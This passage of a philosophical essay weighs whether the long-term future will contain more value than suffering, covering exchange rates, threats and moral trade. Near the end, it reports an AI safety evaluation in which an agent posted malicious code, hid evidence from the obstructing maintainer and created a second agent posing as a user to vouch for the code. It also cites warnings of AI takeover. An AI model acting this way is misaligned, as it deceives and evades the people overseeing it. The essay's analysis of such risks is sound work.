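- the same person, plus one other with welfare −1 and another with welfare 5.

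On the view that adding lives worth living is neutral, a world with one person at welfare 5 is not better than a world with three people at 5, 1 and 1. But three people at 5, −1 and 5 are better off overall than the same people at 5, 1 and 1, because one gains 4 while another loses only 2. The one-person world therefore can't be better than the world at 5, −1 and 5, since it would then also be better than the world at 5, 1 and 1. So adding a miserable life along with a happy one need not make things worse. By similar reasoning, it is hard for someone with this view to conclude that a large future would make things better.

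### What people say about the exchange rate

Surveys are one way to estimate w. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants, who generally thought a population needed more happy members than unhappy ones to be good on balance. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* notes that participants on average wanted at least three happy people for each unhappy one. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it, if 10 others in that world would suffer. The median answer was 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

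In a comment on Vinding's critique, Althaus warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of these studies. A different wording of the question, which should have made no difference, raised the median ratio from between 3 and 4 to 8.5. Changing how intense the feelings were had less effect:

| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Share who must be happy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best bliss imaginable | The worst suffering imaginable | 72% | About 2.6 to 1 |
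| The best bliss imaginable | Very mild suffering | 62% | About 1.6 to 1 |
| Very mild happiness | The worst suffering imaginable | 82% | About 4.6 to 1 |

Participants wanted more than half the population to be happy in every case. If they had been adding up happiness and suffering, a slim majority of blissful people, or even a minority, should have been enough to make up for some mild discomfort. They may instead have been judging whether the world sounded mostly happy. The survey is decent evidence that people do not weigh happy and unhappy lives equally, but it hardly narrows down w.

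People can demand even more pleasure to offset pain when asked about their own actions. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot that asked 14 people whether they would press a hypothetical button to give one person a minute of intense pain and another person 10 minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and none would press it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. They may have refused partly because they believed it is wrong to hurt one person to please another, and not only because they thought the pain would outweigh the pleasure.

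### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Symmetric views face a well-known objection called the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two worlds. The first has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each with welfare of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. The second has 20 billion people living in torment at −100 each, for a total of −2 trillion, and more than 3 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. A classical utilitarian who adds up welfare must prefer the second world because its total welfare is higher. According to Vinding's critique, William MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to the view of population ethics that he favours.

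Giving suffering more weight makes the conclusion harder to reach but doesn't avoid it. If w were 10, the torment would count as −20 trillion, and the second world would count as better once it contained more than 21 trillion barely happy people. A defender of symmetry could fairly reply that nobody has a reliable intuition about the difference between 3 trillion lives and 21 trillion, but many people object to the idea that mild contentment can make up for torture at all.

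The future might resemble this comparison in that even a tiny minority living in constant agony could number in the trillions. Most of the others might have excellent lives instead of barely tolerable ones, which would make the trade-off less repugnant but wouldn't remove it.

On lexical views, the trade-off is not possible, so the conclusion does not follow. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how to derive such a view from two claims that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps 10 billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. The second is that however many good lives there are, enough lives not worth living can outweigh them, even if each is only slightly bad.

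The proof also assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent with one another, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and 10 billion would be no worse than 10 trillion, which contradicts the first claim. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second claim, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so no number of good lives can make up for it.

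Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion and considers which step in the argument to give up. One could accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than 10 billion lives of torture, or hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Allowing that some populations cannot be ranked helps less, because the remaining assumptions still imply that some number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for.

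### Objections to suffering-focused views

The best-known objection is that these views seem to favour extinction. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that someone who wanted only to minimise suffering would have to approve of using a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone. On a lexical view, too, a world with no future people might be better than one in which even one person was tortured. Mogensen points out that Smart overlooked animals, which would go on suffering without us. A theory about which outcomes are better also doesn't determine what people may do, and there may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up welfare. Many readers will still think a theory is mistaken if it ranks an empty world above a flourishing one in which one person is tortured.

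A lexical view could avoid this verdict by applying only to suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. Mogensen mentions this possibility when considering humans and other animals, but it is less reassuring if someone could build minds to suffer as much as physics allows.

Lexical views also have trouble with small differences. If the most severe torture were made very slightly milder but inflicted on a thousand times as many people, the result seems worse. If repeating this change makes things worse every time, then eventually an enormous number of pinpricks must be worse than the original torture. To avoid that conclusion, someone with a lexical view has to say that at some step, a barely noticeable improvement outweighs any increase in numbers. Probabilities raise a similar difficulty, because on these views even a tiny chance of causing extreme suffering might outweigh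 everything else.

Views that simply add up suffering have the opposite problem. In an example by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, one option gives everyone a century of bliss followed by a minor pain, and the other involves a century of torture. With enough people, the minor pains add up to more suffering than the torture, so a view that ignores happiness would choose the torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* notes that classical utilitarians face the same problem if the bliss is removed, and suggests that a lexical view gives the best answer in both cases.

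Shulman suggests that people may underestimate how much suffering the pleasure of hedonium could compensate for, because they know severe pain but have never felt anything like that pleasure. They might change their minds if they experienced both. Vinding replies that nobody has felt the worst possible suffering either, and that we may also be biased in favour of life because evolution gave us a powerful urge to keep living. Vinding also takes seriously an old view, associated with Epicurus, that nothing is better than a state with no pain or disturbance. If that were true, we could discover worse suffering but no great pleasures. But anyone who holds this view has to explain away the common experience of enjoying something without first being troubled by its absence.

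Everyday choices suggest that people don't treat suffering as beyond compensation. They drive to the beach, for example, although they might die painfully on the way. Someone who accepts a one in a million chance of a day of agony for an extra hour of fun is acting as if a million hours of fun were enough to make up for a day of agony, which puts w at about 42,000 at most. Such choices count against a lexical view but are compatible with a very large weight. But people may be bad at thinking about small risks, and an injured driver might wish never to have made the trip. Also, people's willingness to risk their own pain for their own pleasure doesn't show that it is right to make one being suffer so that others can be happy.

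The argument from Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" may prove less than it seems to, for a similar reason. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen suggests that readers sympathise with them because the city is using the child. He does not have the same reaction if the child lives far away and its misery contributes nothing to the city's happiness, though the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld does.

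### The break-even point

Suppose that agents use a share a of all resources to create things of value and a share b to create suffering, and that everything else has no effect either way. If a given amount of resources produces k times as much suffering as value, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much, the future is good on balance only if

a > k × w × b.

For example, suppose a is 20 per cent and b is 1 per cent. The future is then good if kw is less than 20 and bad if it is more. The table gives the balance, a − kwb, in units of the value that agents could create with 1 per cent of all resources.

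| | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 1** | 19 | 17 | 10 | −80 |
| **k = 3** | 17 | 11 | −10 | −280 |
| **k = 10** | 10 | −10 | −80 | −980 |
| **k = 100** | −80 | −280 | −980 | −9,980 |

If equal amounts of happiness and suffering take the same resources to produce, this future is clearly good at the survey's usual ratio of 3. It is terrible at the pilot study's ratio of 100, although the two figures may differ mainly because of how the researchers worded the question. A lexical view makes w infinite for extreme suffering, so the future is bad if any of b goes towards it. If k and w were both 30, a cruel group would need only about 0.02 per cent of all resources to cancel out everything the other agents achieved with their 20 per cent.

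In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus similarly compares two ratios. The first (w here) is how much more important it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. The second (a/(kb) here) is how much more good than bad one expects the future to contain. The more the second exceeds the first, the better the future looks and the stronger the case for preventing extinction. If the first is higher, reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the future's quality becomes more attractive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, agree that people who give enough weight to suffering may not want humanity to settle space, even if the future has a much better balance of good to bad than the present.

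It is easy to count the severity of suffering twice when choosing k and w. Suppose a joule can produce either an hour of bliss or an hour of agony, and that an hour of agony is as bad as 100 hours of bliss are good. If we measure both in hours, k is 1 and w is 100. If we instead define a unit of suffering as the amount that an hour of bliss would offset, k is 100 and w is 1. The product is 100 either way, but combining k from the second method with w from the first would give 10,000.

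A single value of w may also cover kinds of suffering that differ greatly in weight. Althaus imagines someone who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but a week of depression in return for an hour of flourishing. Suppose nine tenths of the resources in b produce mild suffering with a weight of 1, and the rest produce torture with a weight of 1,000. The average weight is then 0.9 + 100 = 100.9, and with k at 1, the suffering counts for about five times as much as the good. Nearly all of that suffering, as weighted, comes from the torture, which uses a thousandth of the civilisation's resources.

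Moral uncertainty is harder to include. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that w is 1 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1,000. The average is 100.9, which gives a balance of −80.9 when k is 1. But one could also fix the value of suffering and average the relative value of happiness, which is 1 with a probability of 90 per cent and 0.001 otherwise, or about 0.9 on average. The balance is then 20 × 0.9 − 1 = 17. The same beliefs make the future look terrible or good depending on which value one holds fixed, and simple averaging gives no reason to prefer either choice.

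Finally, a and b may not vary independently. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that groups who want to fill space with happiness are the same groups that others could threaten with dolorium. If a is high, b might therefore be higher too. By contrast, agents who cared only about survival and growth would have little reason to make either hedonium or dolorium, and competition might favour them because they would use resources only on what helped them expand. Shulman replied by asking whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

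## The case that future agents will mostly want good things

In the break-even formula, a small share of resources spent on suffering matters less when agents spend more on creating value. Many people who expect a good future think agents will spend far more on value than on suffering, because agents often want good things for their own sake but hardly ever want bad things for their own sake.

### The argument from intent

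In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill bases his optimism mainly on this difference in motives. People sometimes produce good things just because they are good, as when a donor wants strangers to be healthy, but people who do terrible things usually want something else, such as land or power. According to *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024), MacAskill thinks that even sadists may act partly to keep power or show their status. He concludes that something close to the best possible future is much more likely than something close to the worst, because it is easier to explain why people would build a flourishing civilisation than why they would fill the galaxy with misery.

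Better technology should make intentions matter more. Anthis breaks the argument into two claims: that people gain more control over the world as technology advances, and that they tend to want good more than bad.

The forum post *An argument for why the future may be good* relies more on people's laziness than on their kindness. People mostly cause suffering when it saves them effort, but the most efficient ways of doing things don't seem to require it. For example, a factory that grows meat without growing an animal doesn't have to feed a brain. As technology improves, suffering should become less useful and easier to prevent, so even people who care only a little would prevent it. The argument is weaker if suffering turns out to be a good way to motivate digital minds.

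### Three kinds of preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the argument more precise by comparing what future agents will want with what we would want after ideal reflection, with better information and plenty of time to think. An agent's preferences are parallel to ours if it values the same things. They are orthogonal if it values things we consider neutral and is indifferent to what we value. They are anti-parallel if it values exactly what we would find bad. Most agents would fall between these points.

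The comparison covers other-regarding preferences, which do not depend on any benefit to the agent. A soldier who wants enemies dead so that his side can take their land has a self-regarding preference. If he hates them enough to want them to suffer even if he gained nothing, that preference is other-regarding. How beings with no power of their own are treated would depend heavily on other-regarding preferences, whether kind or cruel.

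An agent could value countless things, so if its values changed at random, they would be far more likely to end up unrelated to ours than exactly opposed to them. A standard example is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might destroy people to use their atoms, but it would have no particular dislike of happy people. If future agents reflected carefully instead of drifting, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their values would move closer to the ones we would reach by reflecting, so few agents would have values opposed to ours in either case.

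The surveys on cruelty suggest that some people have hateful or vengeful wishes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such wishes to remain in the minority, and point out that laws can further limit their effect. If 5 per cent of a society wanted to torment some powerless group and 95 per cent objected, the majority could outlaw it, and far fewer than 5 per cent might ever do it.

Agents with parallel preferences might fill large regions of space with minds designed to be happy, while very few agents would want to build minds designed to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that in most bad futures, agents will spend nearly all their resources on things we neither like nor dislike. Such futures might be somewhat better or worse than nothing, but good futures would be far better than nothing. They don't claim that most futures will be good.

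### Selection for patience

Competition might eliminate altruists. Altruism probably evolved because people in small tribes often helped relatives, or others who would later help them. More calculating agents could choose to help others only when they benefit from it themselves, and might outcompete anyone who helps more than that.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) that competition won't favour selfish agents over altruistic ones if both plan far enough ahead. Suppose an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist started by making people happy, the rival would take everything else. A sensible altruist would therefore gather resources first too, or join with others to stop the rival. If both plan far enough ahead, they will behave alike for as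 long as they are competing.

Christiano thinks competition favours patience instead. Suppose two investors start with the same amount and earn 5 per cent a year. If one spends four fifths of each year's return and the other spends one fifth, the second will be about 350 times as rich after two centuries. People who care about the distant future may also have more children, or use their political influence to shape institutions that will outlast them.

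This hasn't happened on a large scale, partly because people rarely plan centuries ahead and partly because they can't reliably pass on their values. Children form their own views, and foundations have to hire new staff, who gradually replace the founder's values with their own. Intelligent machines could change this by letting each generation choose the values of the next. People who care only about what happens to themselves would then lose influence to those who care what the world is like in a thousand years.

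Christiano expects humanity's long-term wishes to look much like the moral views people already profess. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future shaped by those wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

Christiano also considers a story in which selfish people bargain and create a world that is good to live in. He puts less weight on it, because selfish people have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure future minds can enjoy their lives. They might fill space with machines that feel nothing. He suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources.

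### Cooperation and the decline of violence

Agents can cooperate without liking each other. Since war wastes resources, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to develop good ways of reaching compromises and to use them often. They add that a civilisation has to coordinate well to survive dangerous technologies, so one that lasts long enough to settle space will probably be good at it. This second argument is weaker if an AI could take over and settle space without cooperating with anyone.

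They also cite Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) for evidence that violence has declined over history. They see this decline as a sign of moral progress, though they admit that the balance of kind and cruel motives is hard to measure. They think people today cause a great deal of suffering mostly out of indifference or laziness.

### Why indifferent agents might torture

An indifferent agent can still have a reason to cause suffering, because it can use suffering as a threat. An AI that wants only paperclips might threaten to torture digital minds unless an altruistic neighbour handed over a planet rich in metal. So even if anti-parallel preferences are extremely rare, deliberately caused suffering might not be.

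Threats also weaken the argument that, because so many preferences are possible, few agents will want exactly what an altruist fears most. An agent that pursued paperclips and ignored everyone else would be unlikely to produce that outcome. But an agent that makes threats has a reason to find out what the altruist fears most and threaten to do it unless it gets what it wants.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that orthogonal preferences can lead to opposed actions. In their example, conservationists want to preserve ecosystems, while other people want to spare wild animals from suffering. Neither group wants what the other finds bad, but they may disagree about whether to protect a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that such groups can often compromise, perhaps by changing the ecosystem so that its animals suffer less. Compromise is less welcome when one side created the dispute to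 gain from ending it. The altruist whom the AI threatened, for instance, would have kept all the metal if the AI had never made the threat.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss blackmail only in a footnote. They accept that agents might create minds designed to suffer, for strategic reasons, especially when altruistic and indifferent agents coexist. However, they argue that uncooperative acts are bad for everyone, so such scenarios should use few resources on average. They add that altruists can trade with indifferent agents. For example, an altruist might pay the owner of digital workers to make the workers' lives pleasant, which might cost the owner little.

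This reply is partly right, since capable agents have good reason to avoid carrying out threats. But an agent can still gain by making a threat, and even capable agents may fail to reach an agreement.

Even if executed threats used few resources, they could cause enormous suffering. A threatener wants to do as much harm as possible at the lowest possible cost to itself, so a well-designed threat would use few resources anyway. Suppose altruists spend 20 per cent of all resources on creating value, and indifferent agents control the other 80 per cent. The indifferent agents set aside 1 per cent of their resources for threats, and carry out one threat in ten. Executed threats then use

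0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0008,

or 0.08 per cent of all resources. That is only 1/250 of what the altruists spend.

By the break-even formula, this future is good unless a given amount of resources can produce more than 250 times as much suffering as value, after weighting for moral importance. The footnote's reply therefore easily succeeds for someone who thinks happiness and suffering are equally important and equally easy to produce. But if the ratio were 1,000, the future would be good only if agents carried out fewer than one threat in forty. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't dismiss threats just because they use few resources.

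Selection for patience doesn't settle the matter either. Patience gives targets more reason to build a reputation for refusing threats, but it also gives threateners more reason to build one for carrying them out. If both did, there might be fewer threats but a larger share of them might be carried out.

### Harm by accident

Persson and Savulescu accept MacAskill's claim about motives, but reply that people can cause terrible harm as a means, as a side effect or by mistake. They also argue that harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill many people today, but could rarely save as many. A living body depends on many parts working together, so damaging one can be fatal. People have built weapons that could kill billions, but no device that could do comparable good. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they often risk serious harm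 to others for smaller benefits.

Persson and Savulescu also question MacAskill's focus on extremes, because even if the best possible future is more likely than the worst, some less extreme bad future might be more likely than either. MacAskill accepts that the worst experiences people can have are much worse than the best ones are good, and that this is a reason for pessimism.

These points show that good things are fragile, but breaking things doesn't always create suffering. If an accident destroys the computer running a digital mind, that mind stops. An accident is also unlikely to produce suffering as efficiently as a mind designed to suffer would, whereas altruists could design minds to be happy. So on a symmetric view, accidental suffering would probably have to use far more resources than deliberate happiness to outweigh it.

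It might do so if digital workers were numerous and mostly miserable. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for these workers could greatly reduce their suffering, because their owners could probably remove most of it and keep most of the productivity. That seems reasonable for workers, whose suffering is a by-product of their work, but it doesn't help the victims of a threat, because someone created them to suffer.

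### Moral progress and farmed animals

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that views on slavery, civil rights and the treatment of women have improved over the past few centuries. Most dictatorships now even pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. But they think this is only weak evidence that people will go on to reach the right values.

One problem is that people today judge the past by values they inherited. If different values had become dominant, people who held them would probably also look back and see progress. Another is that progress may have depended on conditions that won't last. Liberal societies might have spread their values partly because freedom and education made their workers more productive. That advantage could disappear once AI does nearly all the work.

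Factory farming is the clearest counterexample to steady moral progress. It did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Women and enslaved people helped win their own rights by protesting, organising and persuading others, which farmed animals cannot do. Digital minds might be in the same position, especially if their designers made them unable to complain.

Optimists can reply that people farm animals for cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that attitudes towards animals have, if anything, become kinder, and that factory farming is more likely than not to shrink greatly or end. Anthis notes that the example suggests people rarely want suffering for its own sake, but also that their good intentions may do little to prevent it. People could end factory farming now if they accepted some inconvenience, so in that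 sense the suffering is partly intentional.

Cheap alternatives might solve this problem without much further moral progress. They would help less with threats, because a threatener needs the victims to suffer. Protecting those victims would require other people to care enough to restrain the threatener, and people have often not cared enough to protect animals.

### Whether reflection would lead to better values

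Future agents may understand ethics better than we do. They might be more intelligent, have far longer to think, and be able to feel for themselves what another being feels. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. They quote Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because he thinks humans are barely able to do philosophy.

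They nevertheless doubt that everyone would reach the same conclusions. People today may seem to agree about morality partly because they have not yet followed their views very far, just as two people who set out in directions one degree apart are still close together after ten metres but nearly two miles apart after 100 miles. Nearly everyone wants better health, for example, because it helps with almost any other aim. But someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants might disagree completely about which minds to build once they could build any kind.

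Reflection may also leave some biases in place. An agent can correct a mistake it recognises, but a retributivist might reflect for a million years and still believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. People might also keep any bias in favour of life that evolution gave them. And powerful people might not want to reflect, or might ignore any conclusion that they should give up power.

Some people argue for preserving humanity so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument but think it adds little to the case for preservation. Agents good enough to decide against settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly humanely. Indifferent or malicious agents would not hold back, so leaving the decision to descendants would help least in the futures with the most suffering.

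### Whether humane values will keep control

Crawford (2024) points out in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that people with terrible values can be patient too. Nazis and religious fanatics have had long-term visions and been willing to make sacrifices for them. Selection for patience could therefore give more influence to both altruists and people who want to punish others forever.

Crawford illustrates this with an equation from evolutionary game theory. If xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population, then

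dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A group's share of the population grows only while the group spreads faster than average. Suppose far-sighted altruists start as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while short-sighted people make up the rest and spread at a rate of 1. After ten periods, altruists are about 60 per cent of the population, and eventually nearly all of it. Now suppose that 0.2 per cent of the initial population are fanatics who spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share peaks at about 20 per cent after eight periods, when fanatics make up half the population, and then declines.

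Crawford doubts that any fanatical group would spread faster than altruists forever, but also doubts that altruists would outpace every fanatical group. Fanatics tend to do badly in peaceful times and well in crises, when frightened people want simple answers and a strong group to belong to. They may also seize power without hesitation, while careful altruists worry about making an irreversible mistake. Nobody knows the real rates of spread, so the model doesn't show which group will win, but it shows that patience alone would not guarantee good values.

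Tomasik, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, argues more generally that humane values have only a little control over the world today, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. Governments and companies already pursue goals that few of their members would choose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that future agents will have better tools for turning their wishes into collective decisions, but those tools would help only if humane agents remained in charge.

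Christiano now considers it quite possible that future agents won't mostly want good things. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

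Christiano's example at the lectures came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. Nothing in Field's account suggests that the first agent wanted to hurt anyone. It treated the maintainer as an obstacle, as one would expect of an agent with orthogonal preferences.

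The 2013 argument was about what happens when each generation can choose the values of the next, so the warning doesn't contradict it. In a comment under the 2013 post, Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought people would probably manage the transition, but was less than 90 per cent confident. A high risk of takeover within three years makes that gap much more serious. Selection for patience might continue after a takeover, but it would favour patient AI systems whatever their goals. A system whose goal was paperclips could plan ahead as well as one whose goal was happy people.

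An AI takeover would not necessarily lead to vast deliberate suffering, since a single AI that had eliminated every rival would have nobody to threaten. But if its goals were unrelated to ours, it might still cause suffering as a side effect, and it would have no reason to create the happy minds that the optimistic case depends on.

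## How the good and bad cases are weighed against each other

People with good values could shape much of the future without controlling most of its resources, if they could trade with everyone else. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider this the most likely route to a very good future. They also think threats could ruin it, so they have to weigh the good case against the bad one.

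Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that very few possible futures come close to the best. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They doubt that most powerful people will come to share the right values. But a minority might, perhaps as few as one person in a million, and that minority could bargain for much of what it wants.

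### What moral trade could achieve

In a moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that leaves the world better by each person's standards. In one of the essay's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

Such trades achieve the most when the parties want different things. For example, most people might want a comfortable utopia much like the one we would picture today, while a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the small group. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, and the small group might need very little bargaining power to secure this deal.

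Groups with different values can also use the same resources to serve both. If one group values only bliss and another values mainly wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise. Each group might then get 90 per cent of what it wanted, compared with 50 per cent if they split the resources evenly.

Trade could prevent a lot of suffering too. If owners of digital workers controlled 98 per cent of all resources, and treating the workers well used up 1 per cent of the owners' share, a group with the other 2 per cent could compensate the owners in full and keep about half of its own resources.

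The gains shrink when each side wants as much as possible of one particular thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship. Their values look alike, but each group has less to offer the other than it has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

A lot therefore depends on how many people always want more resources. Someone who wants a pleasant life will soon have enough, and might then sell a distant galaxy cheaply. Altruists would compete mainly with others who always want more. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one in 1,000 people were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100 of those who always want more.

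Great wealth might make more people altruistic once they had satisfied their other wants, but so far there is little sign of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Selfish wants can also be open-ended. For example, some people might want to collect galaxies, or to have more shrines to themselves than their rivals have.

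These arguments made MacAskill more hopeful. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

### How threats could undo the gains

The conditions that make moral trade possible also make threats possible. Both require several groups with different values, some way of making binding agreements, and at least one group that cares about something another can easily affect. An owner who would accept payment to treat digital workers well might also realize that threatening to torture them would bring in more money.

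Instead of threatening to cause harm, a threatener could threaten to destroy something good or not to create it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this, because threatening harm usually exerts more pressure for the same resources. They have not studied threats closely and little public writing on them exists, so they don't estimate what share of resources would go to carrying out threats. They consider what would follow if that share were small but meaningful.

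MacAskill (2025) gives a numerical example in the *Better Futures* series. If executed threats used 1 per cent of all resources, and goods and bads weighed equally, even the worst possible threats would lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm they do instead. But if bads weighed 100 times as much as goods, the total would be at most 99 − 100 = −1, so the future would be bad overall however well everyone used the other 99 per cent.

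The first half of the example is reassuring only if people use nearly all the other resources well. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone unsure about ethics should give bads about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. If the future would achieve 10 per cent of its potential without threats, the same 1 per cent of resources would cancel out all of that value at a weight of 10, and a little under half at a weight of 4. Threats can therefore be a serious problem on moderate views about suffering if the rest of the future is mediocre.

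### Whether there is a limit to how good the future can be

The sums so far assume that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. Many people doubt this. They might think that a flourishing civilisation around one star already has most of the value of the best possible future, and that adding a billion more such civilisations would improve things only slightly. On this view, value is bounded above, so no amount of good can raise it past a certain limit.

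The effect of threats then depends on how one combines good and bad. One can count them jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good and applying the limit to what remains, or separately, by applying a limit to the good, assessing the bad on its own, and then combining the two.

A simple formula shows how much it matters whether the negative value of bad things has a limit. Suppose g units of good have a value of g/(1 + g), which approaches 1 as g grows but never reaches it. If the bad also has a limit, b units of bad have a value of −b/(1 + b). If it has no limit, they have a value of −b. The table compares two futures that are both 1 per cent bad, one 100 times as large as the other.

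| | 99 units good, 1 bad | 9,900 units good, 100 bad |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98 | 9,800 |
| Limit on good, counted jointly | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Limits on both, counted separately | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Limit on good only, counted separately | −0.01 | −99 |

If good and bad are counted jointly, a little suffering hardly matters as long as there is much more good. If they are counted separately, the good stops adding up while the bad continues to, so a larger future can be worse than a smaller one with the same proportion of good to bad. A very large future then has a value of about zero if both good and bad have limits, but is terrible if only the good has one.

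Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these possibilities assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources. They reach roughly the following conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future.

| | Bads weigh about as much as goods | Bads weigh much more |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on good, counted jointly** | Likely | Unlikely, because of threats |
| **Limit on good, counted separately** | Unlikely, and worth about zero at best | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
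| **No limit on good** | Uncertain, and unlikely unless others' aims are compatible | Unlikely, because of threats |

Threats are therefore a minor problem in only two of the six cases, the top left and the bottom left. In the bottom left case, the main obstacle is that other people want to use the resources for something else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if someone could prevent the threats, trade would lead to a mostly great future in every case except those with no limit on good. This seems too hopeful when good and bad are counted separately. *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in the series, describes a civilisation that has spread to 10²² stars and is bad in only one part in 10²², or one star system's worth. If one star system's worth of good is enough for a mostly great future, and good and bad have equal limits, then one star system's worth of bad is enough to prevent such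 a future. Altruists would have to end nearly all other suffering as well as the threats, perhaps by paying people to stop causing it.

Threats would be easier to dismiss if joint counting were clearly right, but it has odd consequences. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, joint counting would value the whole at zero, yet adding one pleasant civilisation around one star would make it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this hard to believe. They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, because a terrible future could always be twice as large. They suggest that the least implausible bounded view may count good and bad separately and put no limit on the bad. Threats would do more damage on that view than on the others.

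All these bounded views have a more basic problem. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the limit has almost no effect over such a small range. The limit matters only if it applies to the difference humanity makes. But someone who judged actions this way could prefer an option that gave the universe as a whole worse prospects.

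### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone unsure which of these views is correct might average them, but the result depends heavily on how they put the views on a common scale. *No Easy Eutopia* considers someone who gives three views equal credence. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

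Averaging these numbers gives the worst future a value of −3,334, so a gamble between the best and worst futures would be better than extinction only if the chance of the worst were below one in 3,335. One could instead rescale the views so that the gap between the best and worst futures is the same on each. The same person should then accept the gamble if the chance of the worst future is up to about one in three.

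MacAskill and Moorhouse reject both methods because they depend on the size of the universe. If astronomers discovered that people could reach a billion times more space than they had thought, views with no limit on value would count for far less, which seems absurd. They prefer a method that gives each view the same typical spread between better and worse outcomes. If someone takes suffering more seriously because they are unsure about ethics, how much more seriously they should take it depends on a technical choice that philosophers have not settled.

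### Attempts to put numbers on the balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin with the simplest approach, imagining today's world spreading through space. In their model, people are mostly happy, wild animals mostly suffer, and the result depends on how much small animals count. The future is good if an animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, but bad if its weight is proportional to the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a person would count for a millionth of a person by the first rule and a thousandth by the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in this model, which also leaves out digital minds.

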